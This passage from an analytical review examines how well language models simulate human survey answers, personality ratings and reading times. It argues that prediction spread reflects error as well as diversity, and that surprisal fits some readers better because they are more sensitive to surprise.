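The random forest's predictions had 72% of the spread of the real answers, compared with 67% to 85% for the language models. Post-training cannot explain the random forest's narrower spread, because a random forest is not trained on chat transcripts or graders' preferences. Part of the narrowing comes from the task itself, since best guesses vary less than the answers they predict. A regression that used only demographics had 38% of the spread, as expected from its accuracy of 47.0%.

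Ku and colleagues count the wider spread of the better language models' predictions as an advantage for simulating a population, but whether it is one depends on where the spread comes from. Qwen's predictions varied more than the random forest's but were less accurate, so some of the extra spread must have been error. Removing the models' training to refuse certain requests raised the spread slightly in one model and lowered it in the other two.

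The same caution applies to *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, in which Chiron and three frontier models inferred people's personality traits from their Reddit posts. Chiron's scores had 57% of the spread of the people's own ratings, and the frontier models' scores had 38 to 41%. The paper attributes the narrower spread to post-training. But across five collections of personal writing, the frontier models' scores correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.32 to 0.35. Calibrated guesses with correlations this low would have about a third of the spread of people's own ratings, so the frontier models' scores were, if anything, slightly too varied.

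Models can also get low errors on such tasks by predicting close to the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models asked to infer personality from someone's writing gave scores near the population average or their own default. The predictions clearly reflected the individual in only a few cases, mostly with GPT-4.

Chiron predicted people's answers from their records with an average accuracy of 50.4% over 29 kinds of questions, compared with 38.2 to 41.8% for other models. It led the best competitor by about ten percentage points on the 25 kinds of questions it was trained on, but by only two points on the four that were new to it. Much of its advantage may therefore come from having learned how people in general answer the kinds of questions in its training.

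### Whose reading times models predict

Researchers can test a model's predictions about language against how long a person looks at each word. Readers generally take longer over words to which the model gives a low probability p, and so a high surprisal, −log p. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger, 2024) examined whether surprisal predicts reading times equally well for different readers. The study used eye-tracking data from 61 native German speakers who had also taken 13 tests of vocabulary, memory, attention and other abilities.

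The researchers split the readers at the median score on each test and measured how much a model's surprise values improved predictions based on word length and frequency. All five models, from GPT-2 to Mixtral, improved the predictions more for readers with smaller vocabularies and for readers with lower scores on one test of working memory. On a test of verbal reasoning, only two models showed a clear difference in the same direction.

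Haller and colleagues conclude that the models emulate readers with lower verbal intelligence. They suggest that models treat rare words as unlikely, while skilled readers know these words and hardly slow down. But the same study found that readers with higher scores on most of the tests were less sensitive to surprise in general. If surprising words hardly slow a reader down, even a perfect measure of that reader's expectations would barely improve predictions of their reading times. So the models may predict some readers better because surprise affects those readers more, not because the models resemble them.

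The result was different for entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Entropy predicted reading times better for people with higher scores on two tests of working memory. Whether a model appears to resemble one kind of reader therefore depends partly on which measure the researcher uses.

Surprise values from the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than those from larger models. Haller and colleagues also cite earlier work by Oh and Schuler in which predictions were best after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse. Post-training does not seem to help either. Binz and colleagues cite a finding that base models predict reading times better than instruction-tuned ones, and in their own data, post-training worsened predictions most in experiments on language and reasoning.

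For most of the tests, letting the effect of surprise vary with a reader's score improved predictions of new reading times. But a reader's sensitivity to surprise may change from day to day, which limits how well any fixed description of the reader can work. Haller and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several sessions for each person. They also mention a study by Škrjanec and colleagues that adapted the model instead of describing the reader. Training the model further on texts from a specialist field improved its predictions of how experts in that field read.
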